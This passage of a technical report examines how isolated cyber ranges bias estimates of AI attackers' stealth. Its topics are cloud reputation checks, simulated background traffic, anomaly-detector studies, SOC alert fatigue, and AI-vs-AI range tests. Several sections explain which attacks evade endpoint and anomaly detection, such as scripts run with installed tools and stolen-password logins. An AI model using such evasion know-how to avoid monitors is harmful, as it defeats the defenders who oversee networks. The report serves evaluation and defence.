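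AV-Comparatives warns that false alarms can also be more frequent offline, because the software cannot check the vendor's list of known harmless files. It gives only one false-alarm count for each product, so its results don't show the size of the effect. It also notes that a few products may detect some threats only when offline, possibly because their local scans become more aggressive. For those products, an isolated range could make some attacks easier to detect than they would be in a company.

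### How much novelty reveals

The best evidence that a program nobody has seen before is suspicious comes from a campaign that CAMP tracked in early 2012. The attackers distributed fake antivirus software from more than 13,000 web domains in about two weeks. The median domain lasted less than seven minutes, and each site changed its file about every ten minutes. The researchers submitted one sample to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines, and only one of 40 engines detected it. CAMP had not analysed any of the files either when the campaign began. It still protected users, because it returned "unknown" and Chrome displayed a warning.

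Rajab and colleagues also followed websites whose files had received an "unknown" verdict. By the next day, 74% of those sites no longer appeared in any requests, which they took as a sign that criminals were moving to new sites to avoid blacklists. About 8% of the sites later received a clean label, but when the researchers checked the most popular of these by hand, nearly all were hosting dangerous downloads. They concluded that "unknown" was a very strong sign of malware. The evidence is suggestive, but a harmless site with few visitors might also disappear from one day's requests.

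Their comparison with other services supports the opposite conclusion. They checked 10,000 web addresses of harmless downloads and 10,000 of malicious ones against several commercial reputation services. TrendMicro's service had no record of 65% of the malicious addresses, but it also had no record of 55% of the harmless ones. If one address in 100 is malicious, the lack of a TrendMicro record raises the probability that an address is malicious from 1% to only about 1.2%.

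The researchers also calculated what would happen if each service treated every unknown address as malicious:

| Service | Malicious addresses flagged | Harmless addresses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| TrendMicro | 76% | 59% |
| Symantec | 46% | 24% |
| McAfee SiteAdvisor | 45% | 29.5% |

No company could work with error rates this high. The results concern web addresses, and a service might do better with files. Still, the results show that something ordinary can be new to a vendor.

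CAMP's server classed a file as "unknown" only if it was new to Google, unpopular and not signed by anyone trusted. The browser had already accepted downloads from trusted sites and signers before the server checked the rest. Novelty became useful once these other checks had removed most of the harmless new files.

Judging programs by their prevalence is harder inside a company, which may have programs that its own developers wrote and that no other customer of the vendor will ever run. Updates can also make well-known software count as new. Microsoft's FAQ includes the case of an organisation whose prevalence rule began to block a program after an update. Microsoft's cloud can usually detect that a new version resembles the old one, but a major update may take time to build a reputation. For organisations that often use new versions, Microsoft suggests a setting that only records what the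 rule would have blocked.

### Blocking unknown programs or recording them

What an isolated range loses depends largely on whether a company's software blocks unfamiliar programs or only records them. Blocking may stop a new attack tool immediately, while a record helps only if somebody looks at it.

Microsoft's *Attack surface reduction rules reference* lists three active modes for such rules. Block stops the program, Warn stops it but lets the user override the block, and Audit lets it run and logs the event. The prevalence rule is not among the standard rules that Microsoft recommends everyone enable. Even in Block mode, it notifies the user but raises no endpoint detection alert for the SOC, so an intruder who controls the user's account may learn of the block before any analyst does. The rule does report the event to Microsoft's security portal, where an analyst could find it.

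Official advice on this rule varies. An earlier version of the US military's configuration guide, which appears in Tenable's *Microsoft Defender AV must block executable files*, required organisations to block. The February 2026 version, in STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Defender AV must audit executable files* (2026), requires them to audit. The Center for Internet Security, which publishes widely used configuration standards, also recommends Audit. It says, in text reproduced by Tenable, that some organisations may find blocking too strict, but that the logs can still help people who search for threats. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) sets the rule to Block on all devices in its model configuration.

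In the worked example, the figure for a new tool was 0.09 in the range and 0.61 in production with automatic blocking. An Audit setting can reverse that result. If the prevalence rule is the only reputation signal that would have worked, the company has set it to Audit, and nobody searches the logs, then *g* is effectively zero and the production figure falls to 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. In that case, the range understates the new tool's stealth, because the range's defenders read more of the few local alerts than the company's do. A company that uses Audit may still have Defender's ordinary cloud checks, so the true figure could be anywhere between 0.03 and 0.61.

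A strict policy can also work without the cloud. AV-Comparatives' *Operational Technology (OT) Certification Test 2026* (2026) assessed protection for computers in places such as factories, where there is often no internet connection. In January 2026 Trellix Endpoint Security stopped all five custom attacks on an offline machine. The attacks included disguised programs, an altered copy of a trusted program, and malicious code that a trusted program loaded. The product also allowed a legitimate software update.

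Trellix chose a hardened configuration for the test, which acted on programs of unknown reputation and restricted the creation of new program files. AV-Comparatives does not accept products that need the cloud for these decisions, and it publishes reports only on products that pass. It certified only two in 2026. The result shows that local software can stop unfamiliar programs under a strict enough policy, but it is weak evidence about typical office computers, where people install and update software far more often than on a factory's control system. A similar policy there would interrupt much more legitimate work.

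An evaluator who reports only that a range had "endpoint protection" leaves out much of what a reader needs. Two ranges with the same product could give very different results if one blocks unknown programs locally and the other has a prevalence rule that cannot reach the cloud.

### Attacks that lose little

Isolation matters much less when an attack creates no new program. Microsoft's prevalence rule covers executable files, such as programs and the code libraries they load. If an AI agent writes a script and runs it with software already on the machine, the rule may have no new executable to assess. Microsoft's "block at first sight" feature does use the cloud to check scripts and macros, but only those that come from the internet.

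The temporary lock on ordinary programs has the same limit. By Microsoft's description, it applies to files from the internet, so even in production it would not hold a tool that a model writes on the victim's own computer. Defender might still send a description of the file to the cloud because of something the program did. But the most powerful step, in which the cloud receives and analyses the file before it can run, would often be missing from both the range and the company. The two therefore differ less than a list of cloud features would suggest.

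CAMP would also have had less information, because many of its detections relied on the history of the website or network address behind a download. The fake antivirus campaign, for example, constantly changed its files and domains but used only five network addresses in two weeks, so those addresses could build up a bad reputation. A program written on the spot has no download address, which leaves only its contents, any signature, and the fact that it is new.

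Reputation usually favours an attacker who uses installed administration tools, because these programs are common, old and signed by well-known companies. A system like CAMP would probably accept one without querying its server. Rajab and colleagues estimated that a list of 1,000 trusted signers would let the browser decide on about 85% of downloads locally. Relying on signatures is sensible for a browser, but a trusted signature doesn't identify who is using the program.

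An attacker with a stolen password may not need to bring any files, so the vendor can check little except the address the login came from. The vendor has even less to check when the attacker scans or guesses passwords from inside the network, because those addresses belong to the company. The value of *g* in the worked example, at or near zero for these attacks, is therefore probably right. A local rule that flags an account's first contact with a given server could still help, and it doesn't need the vendor.

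### Repairing the loss

Evaluators can restore some of the missing signals. Antivirus testers faced the same problem when vendors began moving detection to the cloud. In 2009, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body, published *Best Practices for Testing in-the-Cloud Security Products*, which says that a full and fair test has to let products reach their online services. It suggests a filter at the edge of the test network that lets the products' own traffic through and blocks or controls the rest. It also suggests comparing protection with and without access, as AV-Comparatives now does.

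The 2009 guidance mainly addressed malware that might spread or send spam, rather than an AI agent that might look for a way out of the test environment. AMTSO's *Documents* now lists the guidance in its archive, alongside September 2026 guidelines for testing security products that use AI agents.

A filtered connection can also introduce a bias. AMTSO warned that products tested later have had more time to learn about a threat. Similarly, when evaluators run one AI model a dozen times, it may write similar tools in several runs. If Defender uploads a tool during the first run, Microsoft may recognise close copies in later ones. The model would then look less stealthy than an attacker who used the tool once against one company. Evaluators could report the first run separately, but they would have only one such run for each model.

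A range could also hold a copy of a vendor's reputation database. Size may not be an obstacle, since CAMP's database held about 4.75 billion sets of counts in roughly 1.4 terabytes, and Google already kept copies in several places. The vendor would have to agree to share the data, and the copy would slowly go out of date. But defenders could use it to recognise a well-known hacking tool, a signer with a bad history or a popular harmless program without an outside connection.

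A local copy of the vendor's hash database could not recognise a program that the model wrote during the test. A full hash identifies one exact file, and nobody has recorded this one, so the vendor's live database would not contain it either. Microsoft also collects partial hashes, which might reveal that a tool is a modified copy of a known one, but original code may not resemble anything in the database. A lookup in the local copy can still show that the file is unknown. That restores the global first-seen signal, but not the upload and analysis that might have shown what the program does.

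In a quiet range, this restored signal could work too well. Evaluators can make sure the copy includes every legitimate program on the machines, and no employee will install anything during the test, so every unknown file would belong to the attacker. A rule that blocks unknown files would look nearly perfect, but in a company it would also block new versions of ordinary software. Restoring the signal would therefore remove one cause of overstating stealth but introduce a cause of understating it. To avoid this, evaluators would also have to add harmless new programs and updates.

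The safest fix is to look up the files after the run. The range records the hash and signer of every program that ran, and the evaluators later check them against the vendor's service from a separate computer. The attacker never gets a connection, and the service cannot change the run. The service will probably again return "unknown" for a program that the model wrote. The evaluators can then calculate how many of the attacker's programs a company would have stopped if it blocked unknown files, and how many it would only have logged. If they run the same check on harmless programs from a real company, they can also estimate how much legitimate work each policy would interrupt.

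Uploading the files themselves would reveal more. To check Google's malware analysis system, Rajab and colleagues submitted to VirusTotal 1,100 files that the system had just labelled malicious and that VirusTotal had never seen. Ten days later, 99% of the files had been flagged by at least a fifth of VirusTotal's engines. Evaluators could submit a model's tools in the same way to learn whether vendors would eventually recognise them. But a company under attack needs an answer within a minute or so, before the program has done its work. Submitting a tool also gives the vendor a copy, which could affect any later test with a connected product.

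A later lookup also cannot show how the attacker would have responded to a block. If a connected product would have blocked an important program in the second hour of a 15-hour run, the remaining 13 hours would be poor evidence of what the attacker would have done next.

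## What happens to detection when real background activity is added

An isolated range also lacks people doing their jobs. Researchers began to study how that affects detection in the late 1990s, when the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to compare intrusion detection systems on a simulated air force base. The base had no real staff and no connection to the outside world, so it resembled the ranges now used to test AI models.

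### The simulated air force base

*Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) describes the second round of tests. Scripts imitated hundreds of programmers, secretaries and managers, who browsed websites, answered email and logged in to remote computers. Lincoln Laboratory modelled the traffic on measurements from one real base in early 1998, copying the number of connections per day, the rise and fall of traffic over a working day, and how often people mistyped their passwords. It inserted more than 200 attacks of 58 types into five weeks of this activity.

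Some intrusion detection systems use fixed rules that describe known attacks. Others, called anomaly detectors, learn a baseline of ordinary activity and raise an alert when something departs from it. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset*, two of the three training weeks contained no attacks so that anomaly detectors could learn this baseline.

The systems raised fewer than ten false alarms a day, few enough for an analyst to read them all. But Lippmann and colleagues warned that this rate might not hold at any real site, because traffic varies between places and over time. Even on the artificial network, all the systems missed the same ten of the 58 attack types, in some cases because they never examined the part of the traffic that the attack used.

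*Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (McHugh, 2000) criticised the tests at length, mainly the first round in 1998. McHugh found no sign that anyone had checked whether the artificial traffic set off false alarms at the rate real traffic would. Real internet traffic includes much "crud", such as packet storms from badly written software that look just like an attempt to flood a server. The published descriptions of the simulation did not mention such traffic.

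The simulated base also had little traffic. On four days that McHugh sampled, it averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, for a site that supposedly had hundreds of workstations. A university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500 kilobits per second. McHugh expected false alarms to rise in proportion to traffic. If they did, a detector that raised five false alarms a day on the simulated base would have raised roughly 50 to 280 a day in that building.

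The attacks also concentrated on a few machines. A developer who noticed this in the training data could have configured a detector to ignore the rest of the network, which would have cut its false alarms without making it better at recognising attacks.

For the 1999 round, Lincoln Laboratory chose details such as word frequency in emails so that ASIM, an Air Force detection system, would raise about as many false alarms as it did in real use. This is the right kind of check, but it covers only one system, which searched for keywords. The simulation could still be unnaturally clean in other features that detectors examine, such as packet structure.

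In *An analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory evaluation data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) compared the simulated traffic with real traffic from a university department's server. They found regularities produced by the simulation that an anomaly detector could use to spot new attacks with artificially few false alarms. McHugh's description of the network suggests one possible cause. A single Linux computer seems to have generated all the background traffic from inside the base while imitating many machines, some of them running Windows or Macintosh software. Packets from one computer may resemble each other more than packets from a real office do, so anything from a different computer would stand out, whether or not it was an attack.

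Mahoney and Chan then mixed real traffic into the simulation and ran five anomaly detection algorithms on both versions. The algorithms detected fewer attacks in the mixed traffic, but the explanations for the remaining detections were more plausible. Apparently, features of the simulation rather than the attacks had triggered some of the original detections. On this dataset, the artificial background therefore made attackers look less stealthy to anomaly detectors than they would have among real users.

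Researchers kept using the data widely despite its known faults. In *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009) easily extracted many of the artefacts with a tool for exploring network traffic, including the lack of damaged or unusual packets and an unnaturally even distribution of hosts. They also found extreme variation in the traffic over time.

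*Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) explains more generally why anomaly detectors that do well in the laboratory are seldom used in practice. Machine learning works best when new cases resemble its training examples, but an anomaly detector has to recognise attacks after training only on ordinary activity. Ordinary traffic varies enormously even within one network, and much of what is unusual is harmless. Analysts also have to spend time investigating each false alarm. All of these difficulties can be missing from a simulated network, because its designers decide how much variety it contains.

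### How background activity hides an attack

Background activity can make an attacker's behaviour look statistically ordinary, so that an anomaly detector raises no alert. It can also trigger so many other alerts that the one caused by the attacker is hard to find. In the earlier model, the first effect lowers *l*, the chance that local rules raise an alert, and the second lowers *r*, the chance that somebody reads the alert and acts in time.

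To illustrate the first effect, suppose a detector counts how many servers each account contacts in an hour and raises an alert when the count is more than three standard deviations above the average. In a quiet range, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the threshold is 5 and an attacker who contacts 12 servers is far above it. In a company, administrators and backup systems might push the average to 8 and the standard deviation to 6. The threshold is then 26, and the same attacker is less than one standard deviation above the average.

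A fixed rule that raises an alert whenever an account fails to log in 50 times in a minute will catch the same password guessing in a network of ten users or ten thousand. But in the larger network, the alert may wait behind dozens of others triggered by old scripts with expired passwords.

To reproduce both effects, a range therefore needs harmless activity and a limit on analysts' time. Simulated users alone will make attacks harder for an anomaly detector to pick out, but defenders with nothing else to do may still read every alert.

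### Newer detectors on real computers

Much recent research concerns provenance-based detectors. These build a graph of how the programs, files and network connections on a computer affect one another, then look for unusual parts of the graph. Researchers usually test them on newer DARPA datasets, which record staged attacks on machines whose users do fairly simple things.

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, tested five such detectors on data from customers of two commercial security services. They first measured how much of each running program's activity was unfamiliar. In one of the DARPA datasets, over 96% of the programs had less than 20% unfamiliar activity. On a real computer, only about 65% did, and about a fifth of the programs had only unfamiliar activity.

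They then installed a backdoor in a Windows sandbox, an isolated test computer. They trained each detector twice, once on harmless activity from the sandbox and once on activity from a real user's computer, and tested it on the same attack each time. The table gives the chance that a detector ranked a randomly chosen malicious item above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

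| Detector | Trained on the sandbox | Trained on a real user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Orthrus | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Kairos | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Flash | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| NodLink | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Magic | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.87 | 0.60 |

Xiao and colleagues explain that the real user also downloaded files and made network connections, so an attacker who did the same no longer stood out. At its default threshold, Kairos found 42 of the 44 malicious items after training on the sandbox, but an average of 16.5 after training on the real computer.

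Some of the drop has another cause. Flash did worse than guessing and flagged 83% of the harmless items, up from 5%, while NodLink's performance did not drop. Flash was trained on data from a different computer, and the sandbox's harmless activity probably differed too much from that data. A company that trained a detector separately on each machine would avoid this part of the drop.

Attacks can also go undetected on a quiet machine. When Xiao and colleagues ran a different attack in a Linux sandbox, the five detectors averaged 0.51, about the same as guessing. The training data consisted mostly of programs starting and stopping, and the attacker did little except install a backdoor and contact an outside server a few times. Magic, Flash and Kairos ranked this attack better when trained on the more varied Windows sandbox. An anomaly detector needs some variety in its training data, so a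 nearly empty range can overstate the stealth of an attacker who does very little.

The detectors also did poorly on two attacks against real customers, averaging 0.61 on one that used cloud computers to mine cryptocurrency and 0.57 on a long-running theft of information. These attacks differed from those in the sandboxes, so background activity may explain only part of the difference in scores. Background activity also protects an attacker mainly to the extent that the attacker's behaviour resembles it. NodLink, which analyses the text of commands, scored above 0.92 on both attacks, and the miners had encoded their commands in a way that was rare on the victim's computer.

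NodLink succeeded, but it also flagged about 39,800 harmless items on a single computer on the first day of the mining attack. That number overstates the work of reviewing them, because NodLink counted each run of a program separately. The false alarms came from only 321 distinct programs, and the true alarms from 112. An analyst whose tools grouped the alerts sensibly might review them in a few days, though the miners would have been running the whole time.

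Xiao and colleagues also tried to reduce false alarms automatically by grouping programs that behaved alike and treating those that occurred often as harmless. This cut NodLink's false positive rate from about 25% to about 10% on a computer whose activity changed every day. But the method could dismiss an attacker who repeats the same action many times, so a lower false positive rate does not by itself show that a SOC would catch more intruders.

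Published scores for these detectors can make an analyst's job look easier than it is. Moon and colleagues examined 994 alarms raised by a detector called ThreaTrace on one of the DARPA datasets. Only seven were for items that were labelled as part of the attack in ThreaTrace's own list. Its scoring method still gave a precision of 0.94 because it credited detections near a labelled item and ignored false alarms there. An analyst might well find an attack by looking around a nearby alarm, but that takes time. Moon and colleagues also found that a model with a fairly good overall ranking score placed the first sign of one attack 6,754th in its list.

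*How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) reports that several detectors could flag an attack without giving investigators enough detail about the programs involved. Results also depended on the dataset. The paper's own reference detector clearly beat the other learned systems at both ranking and finding malicious items on only one of the main datasets, the one whose records carried the most meaning.

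### What false alarms do to analysts

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 12 agreed that most intrusion detection systems produced an overwhelming number of alerts. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's description of the alarms at a single SOC, not a measured rate. Survey respondents' figures for their own work varied widely. One reported finding a real threat in about one of every 100 alerts investigated, and another in 50 of every 200.

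The interviewees attributed most false positives to benign triggers, which are correct matches on innocent activity. One SOC monitored a company that sold furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The SOC could not switch the rule off, because it might then miss a real attack. The designers of a range would probably not think to include anything like this.

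Analysts also have to keep up with a network that other people change. At one SOC, they investigated a surge of unusual traffic and eventually learned that somebody had installed a new security tool without telling them. The networking team, who sat next to them, didn't know either. Defenders in a range may have a complete map of the network, and only the attacker changes the network.

Even a correct alarm may get no response. Alahmadi and colleagues describe the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. A detection product that Target had recently bought for $1.6 million flagged the attackers' malware. The company's SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm to its SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. The product could have deleted the malware automatically, but staff had disabled that feature. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the security team may have been sceptical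 of the alarm. They add that most SOCs avoid automatic responses because a false alarm could interrupt the business. The same malware would probably have looked easy to stop in a range with automatic deletion switched on and a defender waiting for alerts.

Alahmadi and colleagues cite an interview study by Kokulu and colleagues in which SOC staff did not consider false positives a significant problem. The disagreement with other findings may partly come from different definitions of "false positive". An analyst who doesn't count benign triggers as false positives will report far fewer false positives, even though each benign trigger still takes time to check.

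*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) still describes the number of false alarms as overwhelming, and companies' own AI agents may now be adding to it. Complaints about false alarms are more common than actual counts. The SOC that Yang and colleagues studied logged 115 million network alerts in four years and recorded 11 successful attacks in that time.

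### Networks with no history

A local first-seen rule raises an alert when something happens for the first time on a particular network, such as an account's first login to a given server. The rule can work in an isolated range, but it needs a record of past activity, and a range that evaluators have just built or restored to a saved state may not have one.

Suppose a company has 200 employees who each use ten servers, which makes 2,000 ordinary pairs of account and server. After six months, nearly all of these pairs are in the rule's history, and the rule might raise 20 alerts a day, mostly because of new staff and changed duties. An intruder who uses a payroll clerk's password to enter a research server adds one more alert.

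In a range with no simulated users, the only logins are the intruder's. The rule raises an alert for each of them and for nothing else, so it looks like a perfect detector and the range understates stealth. If the evaluators add 200 simulated employees who start work when the attack begins, the rule may raise 2,000 alerts on the first day. The intruder is then harder to find than in the company, so the range overstates stealth. Many products avoid this problem by recording activity for a while before they raise any alerts. With a two-week learning period, the rule would raise no alerts during a test as short as GPT-6.2 Astra's typical 15-hour run on Zero Energy, and the range would again overstate stealth.

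Learned baselines have the same problem. For the long-running information theft, Xiao and colleagues trained the five detectors on four days of logs from the victim's computer and tested them on another day. They then repeated the test with a baseline from the Windows sandbox, which had recorded little besides system startup.

| Detector | Own history: malicious items flagged | Own history: harmless items flagged | Sandbox history: malicious items flagged | Sandbox history: harmless items flagged |
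|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos | 13% | 26% | 100% | 95% |
| Magic | 19% | 35% | 78% | 78% |
| NodLink | 95% | 13% | 73% | 75% |
| Flash | 25% | 30% | 26% | 39% |
| Orthrus | 0% | 0.08% | 0% | 0.03% |

With the sandbox history, Kairos flagged every malicious item, but it also flagged nearly everything else. Magic flagged malicious and harmless items at the same rate, so its alerts didn't help tell them apart. In a range with almost no harmless activity, an evaluator who counted only detected attacks would think both detectors had improved greatly. Orthrus raised almost no alerts with either history, so the cause was its cautious design rather than a lack of data.

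NodLink benefited most from a proper log history. It found more of the attack and flagged far fewer harmless items, even though the intruder was already active when the four days of logs began. Xiao and colleagues explain that the history helped because the intruder's actions were still rare compared with ordinary ones. Even so, NodLink flagged about 1,500 harmless items on one computer in one day.

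A range normally starts with no intruder activity in its history, which gives its anomaly detectors an advantage. A company, by contrast, may install a detector after an intruder has arrived, and the detector may then learn to treat the intruder's behaviour as normal. This matters most for slow attacks, since an intruder who stays for months has more time to become part of the baseline.

Training on more past activity doesn't eliminate false alarms. Xiao and colleagues trained the detectors on one day of data from the computer whose activity changed daily, then tested them over the next week, when there were no attacks. Three of the five flagged more than 23% of harmless items. New behaviour caused some of these alarms, as when the user downloaded many images during an online meeting. But about half of the false alarms from Magic and Flash involved rare activity that had appeared in the training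 data. In one case, a standard Windows program had run over 2,000 scripts to collect hardware information.

### Putting the background back

Evaluators can add simulated users to a range, as Lincoln Laboratory did. *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations* (Haines, Rossey and Lippmann, 2001) describes LARIAT, a later testbed that the laboratory built to simplify such evaluations. GHOSTS, a free framework from Carnegie Mellon University, controls real programs on a range's computers so that simulated employees browse the web, write documents and send email. Those programs produce their ordinary logs, and defenders have to distinguish an attacker's actions from that activity.

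Adding more activity doesn't necessarily produce realistic false alarms. A detection rule that one real employee triggers every morning with an old spreadsheet macro may never be triggered by a thousand simulated employees who write simple documents. McHugh's criticism suggests the right test, which is to run the same detection rules on the range and on a real company's logs and compare the false alarms from each rule. If a rule raises 300 false alarms a day in the company and none in the range, the simulated users are not yet doing whatever triggers it. Evaluators should also let the simulated users work for several weeks before the first test and save the logs along with the machines, so that learned baselines and rules that flag first-time events have a history each time the range is restored.

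The CAGE challenges, a series of competitions for software that defends simulated networks, include harmless "green" agents that represent ordinary users. In the fourth challenge, the green agents' work could set off false alerts, and defenders lost points if their responses interrupted it, so a defender could not win by treating every alert as an attack and disconnecting every computer. But the organisers chose how often the green agents caused false alerts, so the competition can only show how well a defender copes with a given rate, not what the rate would be in a company.

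MITRE, the non-profit organisation behind the ATT&CK catalogue, runs public evaluations in which security products face imitations of known attackers. In 2024, its evaluation of products for large organisations began to include harmless actions and to report whether products raised alerts on them or blocked them. This exposes products that detect every attack by flagging almost everything. A scripted set of harmless actions is still much smaller and more orderly than a day of real office activity, so the results are a better guide to how well a product tells particular actions apart than to how many alerts its customers will have to read.

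The most realistic background activity comes from a real company. Evaluators can record an attack in an isolated range, insert its logs into a company's own logs, and give the mixture to detection software or analysts. SAIBERSOC did something similar with student analysts and university traffic. The attacker never touches the company's network, and the mixture includes the company's real history and the harmless activity that sets off alerts there. Evaluators can also keep the attack the same and change one condition at a time, such as whether the company's logs are included or whether analysts have an hour or a day to read the alerts. The difference in detection is a direct estimate of the bias, at least for that company.

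Mixing attack logs from a range into a company's real logs can create artefacts. If the attack logs contain a computer name or time format that the company never uses, a first-seen rule may catch the attack for that reason alone. To check for this, evaluators can insert harmless activity from the range in the same way. A detector that flags the harmless activity as often as the attack is probably responding to the range rather than the attack. The company's logs may also contain traces of an undiscovered real intruder, in which case a correct alert would be counted as a false one.

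Moon and colleagues attached extra activity to programs that attackers had used in a recorded attack, and found that the extra activity could itself set off an alert. A simple scorer would count that alert as a detection even if the detector had missed the attacker's original activity.

A recorded attacker also can't react to the defenders, so log mixing can estimate when a SOC would first notice an attack but not what would happen afterwards. The mixed logs would include alerts from the vendor's cloud about the company's own harmless programs, but none about the attack, because it was recorded in an isolated range. Unless the evaluators look up the attacker's files afterwards and add the alerts that a connected product would have raised, the mixture will make newly written tools look even stealthier than the range did.

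## AI attackers tested in monitored ranges

Unlike a recorded attacker, an AI attacker can change course, and so can an AI defender. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, ran attacks on two isolated ranges with and without AI defenders. *Synthetic APTs* reports 20 more attacks on the same ranges, all with a defender. These tests show when a defender first noticed the attacker, which Zero Energy does not.

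### Twenty attacks on two networks

*Synthetic APTs* tested whether an AI model could imitate particular hacking groups. The attacker was always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a prompt describing one of five groups: the Russian state groups APT28, APT29 and APT44, the Chinese group APT41, or the North Korean group Lazarus. "APT" stands for "advanced persistent threat", a label for skilled groups that try to stay in a network for a long time.

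Each imitation attacked both ranges. The enterprise range has about 20 machines and represents a technology company. An attacker who gets in can move around fairly easily, because the designers left default passwords in place and reused some passwords. The military range has about 15 machines, divided between a healthcare provider and a government agency, and firewalls separate the parts of the network.

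The defender was either Opus or alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics, the Spanish company that led both studies. Five groups, two ranges and two defenders gave 20 combinations, and the researchers ran each once. The attacker had about five and a half hours.

The defender had three tools. Wazuh, which works as a SIEM, collected logs from the machines and applied detection rules. Elasticsearch stored the logs and made them searchable. Velociraptor let the defender inspect the monitored computers and run commands on them. All three ran inside the range with no internet connection, so they could not have queried a vendor's reputation service.

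The defender's prompt included a warning that an attacker would soon arrive, the addresses of important machines, and a login that worked on most of them.

### How long the attackers went unnoticed

The table gives the approximate time between the attacker's first action and the defender's first alert or response. The number in brackets is how many machines the attacker took over completely. An AI model compiled the reports behind these figures from the logs, and a person checked them.

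| Imitated group | Enterprise, Opus defends | Enterprise, alias2-mini defends | Military, Opus defends | Military, alias2-mini defends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | 30 min (6) | 8 min (12) | 90 min (0) | not measurable (0) |
| APT29 | 2 h 1 min (3) | 35 min (6) | 35 min (0) | 16 min (0) |
| APT41 | 21 min (4) | undetected (11) | 23 min (0) | undetected (0) |
| APT44 | 49 min (2) | 2 h (10) | 10 min (0) | not measurable (2) |
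| Lazarus | undetected (8) | undetected (10) | 14 min (0) | not measurable (0) |

Thirteen runs have a detection time, with a median of 30 minutes. In four runs the defender never noticed the attacker, although the paper's text gives the number as three. The remaining three runs have no usable time because the attack crashed the range's console in one, the defender's session ended before the attacker broke through in another (APT44), and the third (Lazarus) ended in stalemate. But the APT44 and Lazarus attackers both seem to have been active for some time while the defender was working, so one could reasonably count those two runs as misses.

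Opus detected nine of its ten attackers. Alias2-mini detected four of seven, or four of nine if the two doubtful runs count as misses. Opus's result doesn't confirm the earlier worked example's assumption that a range's defenders handle 90% of alerts in time. Detecting 90% of attackers is much easier, because each attack probably set off many alerts and the defender had to notice only one.

The APT41 imitation made more than 80,000 password guesses in the military range, and the defender, alias2-mini, detected none of them. If each guess had carried even an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of detection, missing them all would have been practically impossible. The defender was probably monitoring the wrong place. In an earlier run with the same range and defender, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that alias2-mini monitored the internal network while every attack hit the outer part. A defender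 can therefore miss a very loud attack even when it isn't overloaded with alerts. This also supports the earlier warning that ten chances to detect an attacker may be little better than one.

### Detection and containment

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues first let Opus attack each range with nobody defending it, then added a defender.

| Range | Defender | Length of attack | Machines taken over | First detection |
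|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | none | 4 h 11 min | 11 | – |
| Enterprise | Opus | 12 h 9 min | 6 | about 2 h |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 | about 20 min |
| Military | none | about 48 h, over several sessions | 16 | – |
| Military | Opus | 6 h 53 min | 0 | 32 min |
| Military | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 | never |

In the enterprise range, Alias2-mini noticed the attacker before Opus did but defended less well. Opus took about two hours to notice anything, but it changed all the domain's passwords, which slowed the attacker considerably. Alias2-mini changed no passwords and, four hours into the run, locked itself out of its own machine by mistake. The attacker took over as many machines against Alias2-mini as it had with no defender.

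*Synthetic APTs* shows the same pattern. The attacker detected fastest, after 8 minutes, still took over all 12 machines, including the defender's. In the military range, detection took up to 90 minutes, but firewalls between network segments kept attackers near the edge of the network. The most useful defensive action in the 20 runs was changing the default passwords on the defender's security tools before the attacker found them.

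The zeros for the military range also make the defenders look better than they were. With no defender, the attacker took over only three machines in its first session there, which lasted 4 hours and 10 minutes. Alias2-mini's run was about as long, so its defence protected perhaps three machines. Even that may overstate its effect, because strong passwords and automatic limits on repeated logins provided most of the protection.

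In the clearest case of detection leading to containment, the Opus defender in the military range noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked its address 16 minutes later. The attacker spent another six hours trying to get around the block and failed.

The number of machines taken over is therefore a poor measure of stealth, since it depends heavily on passwords and network design. Detection time is better, but it varies widely. Across the two papers, Opus attacked the enterprise range six times with Opus defending. The shortest time it went unnoticed was 21 minutes, and in one run it was never detected. The prompts differed, but all the attackers in *Synthetic APTs* began in much the same way, so chance probably explains much of the variation. One run per combination is too few to show which attackers are stealthier.

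### Loud attackers

Most detections came from network scans and repeated failed logins. All 20 attackers in *Synthetic APTs* scanned the network, looked for services and guessed passwords, whichever group they imitated. The APT29 prompt described extremely quiet operations that last for months or years, while the APT28 prompt called for a more aggressive style. When Opus defended the enterprise range, the APT29 imitation went unnoticed for longer than the APT28 imitation, but in the military range Opus found it sooner. The runs lasted five and a half hours, which was too short to test slow attacks.

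Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had also told their attacker to stay quiet by slowing down its scans and password guesses, and to stop and reassess if it saw signs of detection. It still made more than 6,000 password guesses against the Opus defender in the enterprise range. In the military range, its scans set off 4,157 Wazuh alerts within 32 minutes. The researchers concluded that their tests probably overestimate how well defenders detect attackers.

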